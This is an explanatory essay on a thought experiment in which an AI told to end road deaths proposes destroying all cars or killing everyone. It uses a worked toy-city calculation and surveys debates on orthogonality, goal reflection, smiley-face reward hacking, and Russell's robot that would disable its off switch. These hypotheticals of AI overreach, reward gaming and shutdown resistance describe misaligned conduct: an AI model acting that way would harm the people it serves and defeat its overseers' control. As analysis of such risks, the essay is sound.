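# Would a highly capable AI destroy cars or kill people to make the world safer?

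## The traffic-safety example and the two readings of it

The traffic-safety example is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) and the wording of goals. A city tells a very capable machine to end deaths on its roads. The machine searches through possible plans and proposes either destroying every car or killing every person. Both plans roughly fit the instruction, since a city with no traffic or no people has no traffic deaths, but nobody on the city council wanted either.

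Writers on AI disagree about what such an answer would show. Some argue that a system that proposes absurdly harmful solutions lacks intelligence, which is known as the argument from absurdity. Others argue that the system would be doing its job well, but that the job was badly described. On this view, called the overreach argument, the better a system is at pursuing a narrow goal, the more likely it is to find and take harmful extreme actions.

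### Absurdity and overreach

An instruction to end road deaths makes sense only if the speaker and listener both understand that people have places to go and want to arrive alive. A listener who responds with mass killing has misunderstood the instruction, and someone who misunderstands language that badly is unlikely to be able to outwit a whole city. The machine in the story would therefore have to be brilliant and dense at the same time, which, according to the argument from absurdity, is impossible.

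In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Mitchell argues that a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop along with its common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper its pursuit of any one goal. She admits she cannot prove that general intelligence requires these to develop together. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases his argument on how language models work. These systems, which underlie chatbots, write by predicting a plausible continuation of the text so far. If a user asked one for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material is, in his view, zero, even if it had information on how to turn living tissue into paperclips. He reasons that the idea is "preposterously alien" to everything the model learned from human writing.

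The psychologist Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, reaches the same reassuring conclusion by a different argument. He grants that a machine designed only to make paperclips might well wreak havoc, but says that is exactly why no one would ever put one to work. Unlike the argument from absurdity, this is a claim about the good sense of engineers, and it could be true even if machine intelligence and machine goals were unrelated.

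The overreach argument starts from the premise that a machine good at pursuing a goal is good at finding plans that score well on it, and that anything the goal leaves out doesn't affect the score. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, illustrates this with an imaginary system whose goal is to cure cancer. The system rates plans by how little cancer remains, how soon, and how likely they are to succeed. Launching the world's nuclear missiles scores very well on all three. A system with the same goal but ordinary human abilities would do medical research because it would have no better option, so the danger comes from the additional options that greater ability brings.

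*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts that an intelligent system may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but denies that the prediction by itself changes what the system does. The argument also doesn't require the machine to be hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, though it also warns against concluding that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

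The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heylighen himself says that if a developer forced a language model to maximise one quantity, this would push it towards loopholes. (He also thinks it would make the system less intelligent, and that no computer could work through all the steps of a plan to exterminate humanity.) The overreach argument applies only to systems that maximise something narrow. Much of the disagreement is over whether highly capable machines will do that.

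### The terms, applied to traffic

A system's *objective* is what its way of choosing actually works towards, whatever its designers intended. Engineers often write an objective down as a formula, called the objective function. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a definition of this function as "effectively a master specification" for the system's goals. In a system that learns from examples, the actual objective can differ from the formula.

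The *intended goal* is what the people giving the instruction want, including what they leave unsaid. The council wants residents to stop dying on the way to work, but it also wants them to get to work, which it would consider too obvious to mention.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, here the yearly count of road deaths. The count is a good guide as long as the council would welcome every available way of lowering it. Engineers already face a mild form of this problem when a self-driving car does very well at avoiding contact with moving objects but drives in ways people don't want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars so safe that they crawl along and brake until their passengers feel sick. The researcher Dorsa Sadigh told the magazine that in San Francisco she has often sat behind one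 that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on its objective. A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. The council wants a lower death count so that people go on living, which makes the lower count an instrumental goal. A machine that takes the instruction as its whole purpose treats the lower count as a final goal, and most of what goes wrong in the example comes from this difference.

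### A toy city

Suppose the city has 1,000,000 people and 100 road deaths a year. That rate is slightly lower than in the United States, where car accidents kill nearly 40,000 people a year, according to *Banning self-driving cars will not atone for urban planning’s sins*. All the other numbers in the example are invented, and only the ranking they produce matters.

The machine can redesign the streets for lower speeds, replace human drivers with automated cars, destroy all cars, or kill everyone. "Cars" means all motor vehicles, including ambulances and delivery lorries, so destroying them causes early deaths from untreated emergencies and lack of food. The average resident lives 80 years, and each year 12,500 people are born and 12,500 die. Someone killed on the road loses 40 years of life, while someone who dies early from any other cause loses 20.

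| Option (all figures invented) | Road deaths a year | Other early deaths a year, against today | Life-years lived in the city each year | Mobility (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street redesign | 30 | 30 fewer, as people walk more | 1,003,400 | 90 |
| Automated cars | 20 | no change | 1,003,200 | 110 |
| Destroying all cars | 2 (bicycles, trams) | 3,000 more | 943,920 | 30 |
| Killing everyone | 0 | 1,000,000 at once, then none | 0 | 0 |

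The life-year column describes the city after each policy has run for a long time. If the city prevents one road death every year, eventually 40 more people are alive at any given time, which adds 40 life-years each year. The redesign therefore adds 70 × 40 + 30 × 20 = 3,400 to today's million life-years. Destroying all cars adds 98 × 40 and subtracts 3,000 × 20, a net loss of 56,080.

Now give the same four options to a perfect optimiser, with four different wordings of its objective.

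| Wording of the objective | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest road deaths from next year | Killing everyone | Destroying all cars | Automated cars | Street redesign |
| Fewest deaths ever | Killing everyone | The other three tie | | |
| Most life-years | Street redesign | Automated cars | Destroying all cars | Killing everyone |
| Life-years plus mobility, with a ban on killing | Automated cars | Street redesign | Destroying all cars | Killing everyone (banned) |

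If the objective is "fewest road deaths from next year", killing everyone scores better than destroying the cars, because two cyclists would still die on the road without cars. The million people killed don't count, because they die this year and not on the road.

The goal of "fewest deaths ever" is worse, though it sounds far more humane. Each resident will die once whatever the council does, so safer streets change when people die but not how many die. The only way to lower the total is to have fewer people born. Killing everyone now fixes the total at one million, while each of the other options adds another 12,500 for every year the city lasts. (A ban on births would tie with killing everyone, and if hunger lowered the birth rate, destroying the cars would rank second on its own.) If only deaths in the next fifty years count, killing everyone comes last, because the other options take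 about eighty years to cause as many deaths. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) reprints a similar medical example from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which software meant to reduce cancer finds that the most effective compound is one that kills people before they are old enough to develop cancer.

Maximizing life-years correctly ranks killing everyone last, which protects the residents but not their ability to get around. Suppose the city found a way to run ambulances and food deliveries on tram tracks, so that destroying all cars caused 20 extra deaths a year instead of 3,000. Destroying all cars would then gain 98 × 40 − 20 × 20 = 3,520 life-years a year and overtake the street redesign to rank first, even though mobility would still be at 30. The same would happen with any figure below 26 extra deaths.

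The remaining wording also counts mobility, with each point worth 50 life-years a year. Automated cars score 1,008,700, the redesign 1,007,900 and destroying all cars 945,420. Somebody has to choose that rate, and below 10 life-years a point the redesign scores highest instead. The ban on killing doesn't change the result here, because a dead city scores zero anyway. It would change the result if the council added it to "fewest road deaths from next year", because the machine would then destroy the cars.

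Bans are also hard to word. *Superintelligence FAQ* asks whether "cure cancer without killing any humans" rules out releasing a virus that does the killing, and points out that a stricter rule against causing any death might also forbid the real cure. In the toy city, a strict rule would forbid automated cars, which kill 20 people a year while saving 80, and a loose one would allow the 3,000 deaths from missing ambulances and food. These figures show how much the outcome would depend on the wording if a real machine had one of these objectives, but they are not evidence about whether one would.

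### Taking away cars and killing people

The example puts two quite different proposals side by side. Destroying every car is an extreme version of a policy that cities already pursue in part. *'Zero Traffic Deaths' Movement Gaining Speed in Major U.S. Cities* (Morris, 2016) reported on American cities adopting the same goal that the council gives its machine. RAND's *The Road to Zero* recommends reaching it through lower speeds where crashes are likely, changes to the roads, enforcement and better trauma care. Scrapping every vehicle would undo some of this, because trauma care needs ambulances. Many city residents campaign for car-free streets. The law article *A Future Without Human Driving* (Seidman and Gaon, 2020) describes a love-hate relationship with cars, which bring in the people a city's economy depends on but also cause congestion, take up parking space and kill people. Somewhere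 between a car-free street and a city with no vehicles, the losses outgrow the gains, and sensible people disagree about where.

Killing residents makes no sense even on a small scale. The council wants the count to fall because it wants the residents alive, and a plan that kills them defeats that purpose.

The argument from absurdity is strongest against the idea that the AI would kill people. It is much weaker against the idea that the AI would destroy cars, since an adviser who recommended a city without cars might be badly wrong, but nobody would conclude that the adviser couldn't think. The overreach argument is stronger for the cars than for the killing. A designer could easily leave out mobility or give it too little weight, and that would be enough to get the cars destroyed. To get everyone killed, the designer would have to leave out the value of the residents' lives, and Pinker's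 point that people would notice has much more force there.

### Older relatives of the example

Earlier fictional versions divide along the same line. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding, 1947) is about mechanical servants called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They follow it sincerely and do keep people safe. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, their directive forbids anything dangerous, exciting or new. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* adds that they operate on the brains of masters who find the protection frustrating. The humanoids behave much like an optimiser that maximises life-years and gives no weight to mobility or choice, and they would soon have stopped everyone from driving.

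Troynovant also compares the motto with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and finds the same basic principles in both. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. Read literally, the clause about inaction requires a robot to stop people from driving.

The traffic-safety example has older philosophical predecessors, most of them bleaker. A gentle one is the story of the sorcerer's apprentice from the film *Fantasia*, which *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) retells with a robot that earns a reward when a cauldron is full and floods the workplace. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) repeats a story credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar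 system into a computer to work on it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the goal is to make paperclips, and a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, starts turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

The most similar example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Mitchell quotes it in order to reject it. A superintelligent climate control system, told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decides to reduce the human population to zero. In the paperclip story, people are raw material or an obstacle, whereas in the climate and traffic stories they cause what the machine has to reduce, so removing them is the most direct way to meet the target.

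Such stories can put off the people they are meant to persuade. The post *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* complains that every example its author had come across seemed "kind of silly", and that critics stop engaging when the obvious response is to ask why anyone would build that. Salib and Goldstein's AI Frontiers commentary, *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), accepts that language models don't resemble the single-minded machines in the classic arguments, but argues that they bring their own risks.

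### Thinking of it, proposing it, preferring it, doing it

"Would the machine kill everyone?" runs four questions together, and people on both sides slide between them.

The system would think of the action only if it lies in the space of options that the system searches. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this point with chess. A program that can only make moves on the board will never discover the strategy of attacking its opponent, but it should surprise nobody if a military drone that has learned chess discovers it. Similarly, a program that sets the timing of traffic lights cannot send cars to the crusher, whatever its objective. A language model's range is nearly as wide as human writing, which now includes the paperclip story. Heylighen acknowledges in passing that this story is the one thing in a model's training that might point it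 towards the idea.

Proposing the action here means recommending it to somebody, which is very different from thinking of it. A good safety analyst, human or otherwise, might list "kill everyone" to show the council that its wording needs work. Heylighen's zero applies to recommendations, so a system could satisfy it and still be able to describe the plan in detail.

Whether the AI would rank the action above the alternatives depends on its objective, and this is where the two arguments directly disagree. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that fills the world with cubes. They say the machine isn't mistaken about what is worthwhile, because it was never trying to achieve what is worthwhile. This reply relies on the orthogonality thesis,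 the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Mitchell's position amounts to denying that thesis for general intelligence. The AI also might not propose the action it prefers, since a machine that ranked killing first and foresaw the council's reaction would have a reason to recommend something else.

The AI could carry out the action only if it had the means and nobody stopped it in time. In the Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell suggests that even a robot sent for coffee would have an incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Whether such incentives arise in practice is a separate question from whether the robot has a sensible understanding of its task.

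A chatbot's refusal to recommend mass killing shows what it will propose, but not what an agent with a narrow objective and access to real systems would do. Even if a proof shows that some objective ranks killing first, a machine with that objective would still need weapons to act on it. A preference for removing cars would be easier to act on. A city might reasonably let its traffic system close roads, and the early closures would look like good policy.

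## What counts as intelligence

Whether the argument from absurdity works depends on what "intelligent" means, and the two sides often use the word differently.

### Skill at reaching a goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who plans a burglary well is intelligent in this sense, and so is a machine whose plan would reduce road deaths to zero.

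Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a similar idea a mathematical form. In their framework an agent (anything that acts) and an environment (whatever it acts on) take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

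| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
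| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

An environment whose shortest description takes 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest description takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen.

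Breadth matters a great deal in this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future. No computer could run AIXI, and none could calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

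An agent earns no credit under the formula for judging its goal, because the goal is set by the reward rule, which is part of the environment. The toy city with a reward for fewer road deaths is therefore a different environment from the same city with a reward for life-years. Given the city's four options, a perfect agent would kill everyone in the first environment and redesign the streets in the second, and it would get full marks in both.

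*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections to the measure. First, the scores depend on which computer runs the programs that define K. Second, an agent's score depends almost entirely on simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. Neither objection helps the argument from absurdity, since different weights would still reward the agent for the killing.

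A choice can also be intelligent in this sense and end terribly. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible person says yes to the thirteenth without hesitation, and the stranger shoots them. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The person who is shot is unlucky, whereas the traffic machine knows that its plan kills people. Even so, the formula counts the deaths against it only if they lower the reward.

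### Judging the goal as well

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this skill instrumental intelligence and contrast it with the general intelligence that people have. Someone with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask what it is for. In their example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lose on purpose. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to work out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. By this standard the traffic machine is like a very capable foot soldier, because it has found a way to carry out the council's order without considering why the council gave it.

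Mitchell asks for more than reflection. She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest. Even apparent defects such as irrational biases may be part of what allows people to live in groups. She takes an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons do elaborate calculations, but nobody can use them to add up a grocery bill, and a machine's thinking might be cut off from its own circuits in the same way. If so, a mind with human breadth and a computer's speed and precision may be a myth. (A person who can't add fast can buy a pocket calculator, though, and presumably a thinking computer could use one too.)

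Mitchell's claim that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement could be a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, it is true, but the council still wouldn't know what a machine without those qualities could do. If it is a prediction that no machine will become broadly competent without them, it would be very reassuring, but the evidence comes only from humans. People acquire competence and values together as they grow up, but that doesn't show that competence requires values. Nor does it show that competence requires good values, since many people with common sense and excellent social skills have organised mass killings.

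### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's definition allows for the orthogonality thesis, his claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from his picture of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point on the graph. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

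*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that are easily confused. The weak form is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any set of motivations. The strong form is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any set of motivations. Bostrom states the weak form, and adds in a note that a combination can be logically possible but hard to build.

The weak form is enough to answer the objection that the machine in the traffic story could not exist, but it gives no reason to expect one. The strong form would give a reason, but it is hard to believe because developers don't choose goals at random. Bostrom himself says that one way to predict a machine's goal is to find out who will build it and what they want. He does think that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values, but this is a claim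 about engineering, and the thesis could be true without it.

The idea behind the thesis goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe that the residents want to live, and even that killing them would be wrong, without any motive to spare them. Bostrom says that Hume's view can support the thesis but isn't necessary for it. Even if some beliefs do motivate action on their own, a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine could be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

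Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers think requires more. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares normally about his future pains, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. The man might, for example, be very efficient at scheduling his most painful dental work for Tuesdays.

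### Müller and Cannon's charge, and Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but reject the usual case for AI catastrophe that relies on it. They reduce that case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together these seem to imply that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon argue that this reasoning is invalid because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, since writers explain superintelligence as human intelligence with more of everything, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence.

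They don't think the argument works even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a machine that far exceeds people should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the machine no longer looks dangerous. To become a threat, a chess program has to think beyond the board, about its electricity supply and the people who might turn it off, and a system that can do that looks like a general intelligence.

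Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who predict an AI catastrophe expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its insights arbitrary.

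The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He works through Müller and Cannon's list of reasons why a superintelligent machine might keep a terrible goal. He rules out that it is unable to reflect on its goals, since a superintelligence can by definition do whatever human minds can. He leaves open whether it might be able to reflect on them but not bother, and suspects that the answer depends on the design. The idea that it might revise its goal and then fail to act on the new one makes no sense to him, because a machine's goal is what it acts to achieve.

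The remaining case is a machine that reflects on its goal and keeps it, which Häggström thinks would nearly always happen. A machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and while it is still reflecting, its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal will almost always lead to more. (His exception is a machine in the power of a stronger one, where the stronger machine offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets if the weaker machine refuses.) In the toy city, the machine would compare "fewest road deaths" with "most life-years" by counting road deaths, so it would keep "fewest road deaths" as its goal.

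Häggström uses the same idea to answer the charge of arbitrariness. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, and it concludes that killing everyone doesn't, because for this program negative utility means fewer games won. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and likewise less likely to accept a moral claim that is false by the mind's own standard.

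This reply is convincing for a machine that judges everything, including itself, by a single settled goal, but much less so for other machines. Bostrom says that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. A machine with goals that jumbled would have no fixed standard to protect, and reflection could lead it to adopt almost any goal. Häggström admits that his argument is a little circular, since he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

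The reply would also fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even this might not save the residents, because if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to replace people with matter arranged to feel pleasure more efficiently.

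This matters less for the traffic example than for human extinction. Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A system with authority over a city's roads could take away the cars without being superintelligent or thinking beyond traffic.

### Would a mind without values get lost?

Heylighen makes a different argument against the orthogonality thesis. He argues that intelligence with no values to guide it could not cope with the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰ possible games, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, and in ordinary life the possibilities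 have no limit.

This is his version of the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a system can pick out what is relevant without first checking everything. Animals can do this because they have values. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without investigating what the berry contains. Such values filter out what doesn't deserve attention, and he says language models absorb similar filters from human writing.

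Without the filters, a machine with only a single goal, such as making paperclips, would have to list every possible obstacle, from hurricanes and termites to nesting birds, find a remedy for each, and check how the remedies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but introduces rust. For this reason, Heylighen thinks no computer could plan the extermination of humanity.

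Chess programs are a good test of this, since chess has the explosion he describes and computers play it far better than people do. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and played against itself to learn to estimate which moves are worth examining and how likely a position is to lead to a win. It uses these estimates to search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It has no human ethics, and it didn't learn its preferences from human games.

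Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and by that definition AlphaZero has many. So he is right that an effective mind needs preferences about intermediate steps as well as its final goal, but it doesn't follow that those preferences have to be human or kind. The only general-purpose shortcut he recognises is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking whichever next step looks like an improvement. A traffic machine could learn that closing one road lowers the death count a little and that closing a second lowers it further. If it kept closing roads, it would eventually rid the city of cars without having to compare 10⁸⁸ plans.

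He fairly answers the comparison with games by pointing out that a board game has fixed rules and a program can play it millions of times, while nobody can practise running a city that way. A machine may have to learn about real cities from what people have written, and it could pick up people's preferences along with the facts. This makes it harder to see how a search would end in killing everyone, since there are no small successful steps to learn from. But the endless list of obstacles rules out only a perfect plan, and a plan can do harm without being perfect. People have started wars, and sometimes won them, without listing everything that might go wrong.

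### Philosophers who reached the same conclusion

The argument from absurdity also depends on the assumption that only a poor thinker would reach a monstrous conclusion, but moral philosophers often reach such conclusions, usually deliberately.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.

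The reasoning is valid, and it closely resembles what the optimiser does in the toy city when its objective is "fewest deaths ever". Suffering, like death, comes with every life, so fewer lives mean less of it. But Smart thought that using the weapon would be wicked, and he took that as a reason to reject the principle.

Popper had two other principles, which Smart gives as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who exterminates humanity presumably breaks both, so they serve the same purpose as the ban on killing in the toy city. Smart answered that anyone who takes the duty to minimise suffering seriously would let that duty override both principles. A ban on killing would also fail if a machine could trade it off against its main objective.

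According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius used this argument before Smart, in Swedish in 1955, against his own moral theory. Knutsson doubts that it is a reason to abandon negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, for traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. Traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it approves of painlessly killing everyone in a paradise if slightly happier beings will replace them. Müller and Cannon, who emphasize reflection, think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

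Nobody thinks Smart or Hedenius was stupid because of this. Unlike the machine, Smart could judge the conclusion by something other than the principle he was testing, because he was more certain that exterminating humanity is wicked than that minimising suffering is the whole of ethics. He didn't need a complete moral theory for that, only a firm conviction about one case.

To do the same, a machine would need a standard that didn't come from its objective and could override it when the two conflicted. In practice, it would treat the council's instruction as a possibly flawed attempt to say what the council wants. Häggström's account of reflection suggests that a machine built around one objective would never develop such a standard by itself, so its designers or its training would have to supply it. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise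 a worthier goal and switch, Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until something worthier came along. Bostrom allows for final goals like that, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

A machine that kills the residents to improve the road statistics is not intelligent if the word means able to judge one's own goals, but it may be very intelligent if the word means good at reaching goals. Two people could disagree about the word and still agree about everything the machine would do. Bostrom warns that questions about whether a system is rational or its behaviour justified should not hide the possibility that it fails those tests and is still very powerful. Legg and Hutter likewise say that a high score on their measure would mean something even if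 nobody considered it a measure of intelligence.

There is also a factual disagreement about whether the machines people actually build can be broadly competent without having human values. If, as Heylighen believes, a system can learn to act effectively in the world only by absorbing human preferences, then the machine in the traffic story is unlikely to exist, whether or not it would count as intelligent. AlphaZero is evidence that a machine can be competent at chess without human values, but chess is much simpler than a city.

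## Knowing what people want and acting on it

A machine without human values might still understand human values very well, much as an atheist can understand a religion. The argument from absurdity starts from that understanding and ends with a prediction about behaviour. Applied to the traffic machine, it has three premises:

1. A highly capable system understands what people mean by an instruction.
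2. It therefore sees that the council did not mean it to destroy the cars or kill the residents.
3. A system that sees this will not do it.

If all three premises are true, the machine will neither destroy cars nor kill people. Premise 1 is hard to deny for any machine that could outwit a city, since outwitting people requires predicting them. Premise 2 is obvious for the killing but less certain for the cars, because the council may never have decided how much mobility it would give up to save a life. If it hasn't, even a machine that could read intentions perfectly would have no intention to find.

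The argument depends mainly on premise 3, since it is the only step from what the machine knows to what it does. People often know what someone meant and do something else. A tax adviser may understand exactly what the legislature meant to tax and use that knowledge to find a gap in the wording, because her client pays her to lower the bill.

### Smiling faces

The oldest exchange over whether a machine could be like the tax adviser concerns a proposal Hibbard made in 2001 and defended in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He wanted superintelligent machines to have a built-in ability to recognise human facial expressions, voices and body language, so that signs of happiness, such as smiles, could serve as their reward.

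Yudkowsky had used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a real smile. A superintelligence rewarded by that network could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. It would have seemed to work well during development, when it could earn the reward only by making people smile.

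Hibbard objected that this story requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

There is no contradiction if the machine has two parts. One part models the world and may distinguish smileys from faces perfectly, while the other gives out the reward and scores both alike. The machine's choices follow the score, so its ability to tell the two apart doesn't protect anyone. Hibbard's own framework allows such a machine, because he describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a way of separating an AI's motives from its means.

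Hibbard also had a more practical objection, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*: by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any person and that no smiley will fool. In an email exchange, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky maintained that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and rewards, and that a critic can always appeal to some better implementation without specifying it. Hibbard answered that trivial failures by a few primitive networks did not demonstrate a general problem.

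Hibbard may well have been right about the smileys. But Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that even if the network accepted only real smiling faces, the machine would produce as many of them as the available matter allowed. Loosemore (2014) quotes this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* in order to attack it. The traffic machine has the problem Yudkowsky described. In the toy city, killing everyone still ranks first even when the counter never misses a road death.

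### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore's main example is the Maverick Nanny, a machine whose goal is to make people happy. It puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked with pleasure, even though they protest. Like Hibbard, he finds it odd to call such a machine superintelligent.

Loosemore also argues that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know a good deal about its own weaknesses. It would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, new information may overturn its conclusions, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. When its programmers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, he says, the story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care, because its conclusions must be right. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

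A machine that followed the doctrine while knowing its own fallibility would have an enormous contradiction at its core. In a longer version of the essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asks why the contradiction would cause trouble only once. A machine that ignores inconvenient evidence about the drip would probably have ignored other inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and then it could hardly have become superintelligent. He insists that this argument relies only on consistency, not on human morality.

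Whether there is a contradiction depends on what kind of goal the machine has. Suppose the goal is an English sentence, "make people happy", and the machine has to work out what it means. If the machine concluded that happiness is a matter of dopamine, it could be wrong, and the programmers' protests would be strong evidence that it was. A machine that ignored them would be reasoning badly, so Loosemore's argument works in this case.

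Now suppose the goal is a number that a program computes, such as the amount of dopamine in human brains. The machine can treat its measurements as uncertain, as Loosemore wants, and repeat them whenever someone complains. But the complaints are evidence about what the programmers wanted, not about how much dopamine there is. The machine can conclude that the programmers made a mistake and carry on without contradicting itself, because correcting their mistake was never part of its goal. Similarly, the council's horror would not change the traffic machine's estimate of next year's road deaths.

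Loosemore also proposes a remedy he calls checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine designed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. He thinks Yudkowsky must be assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive, when a designer could simply rank it lower.

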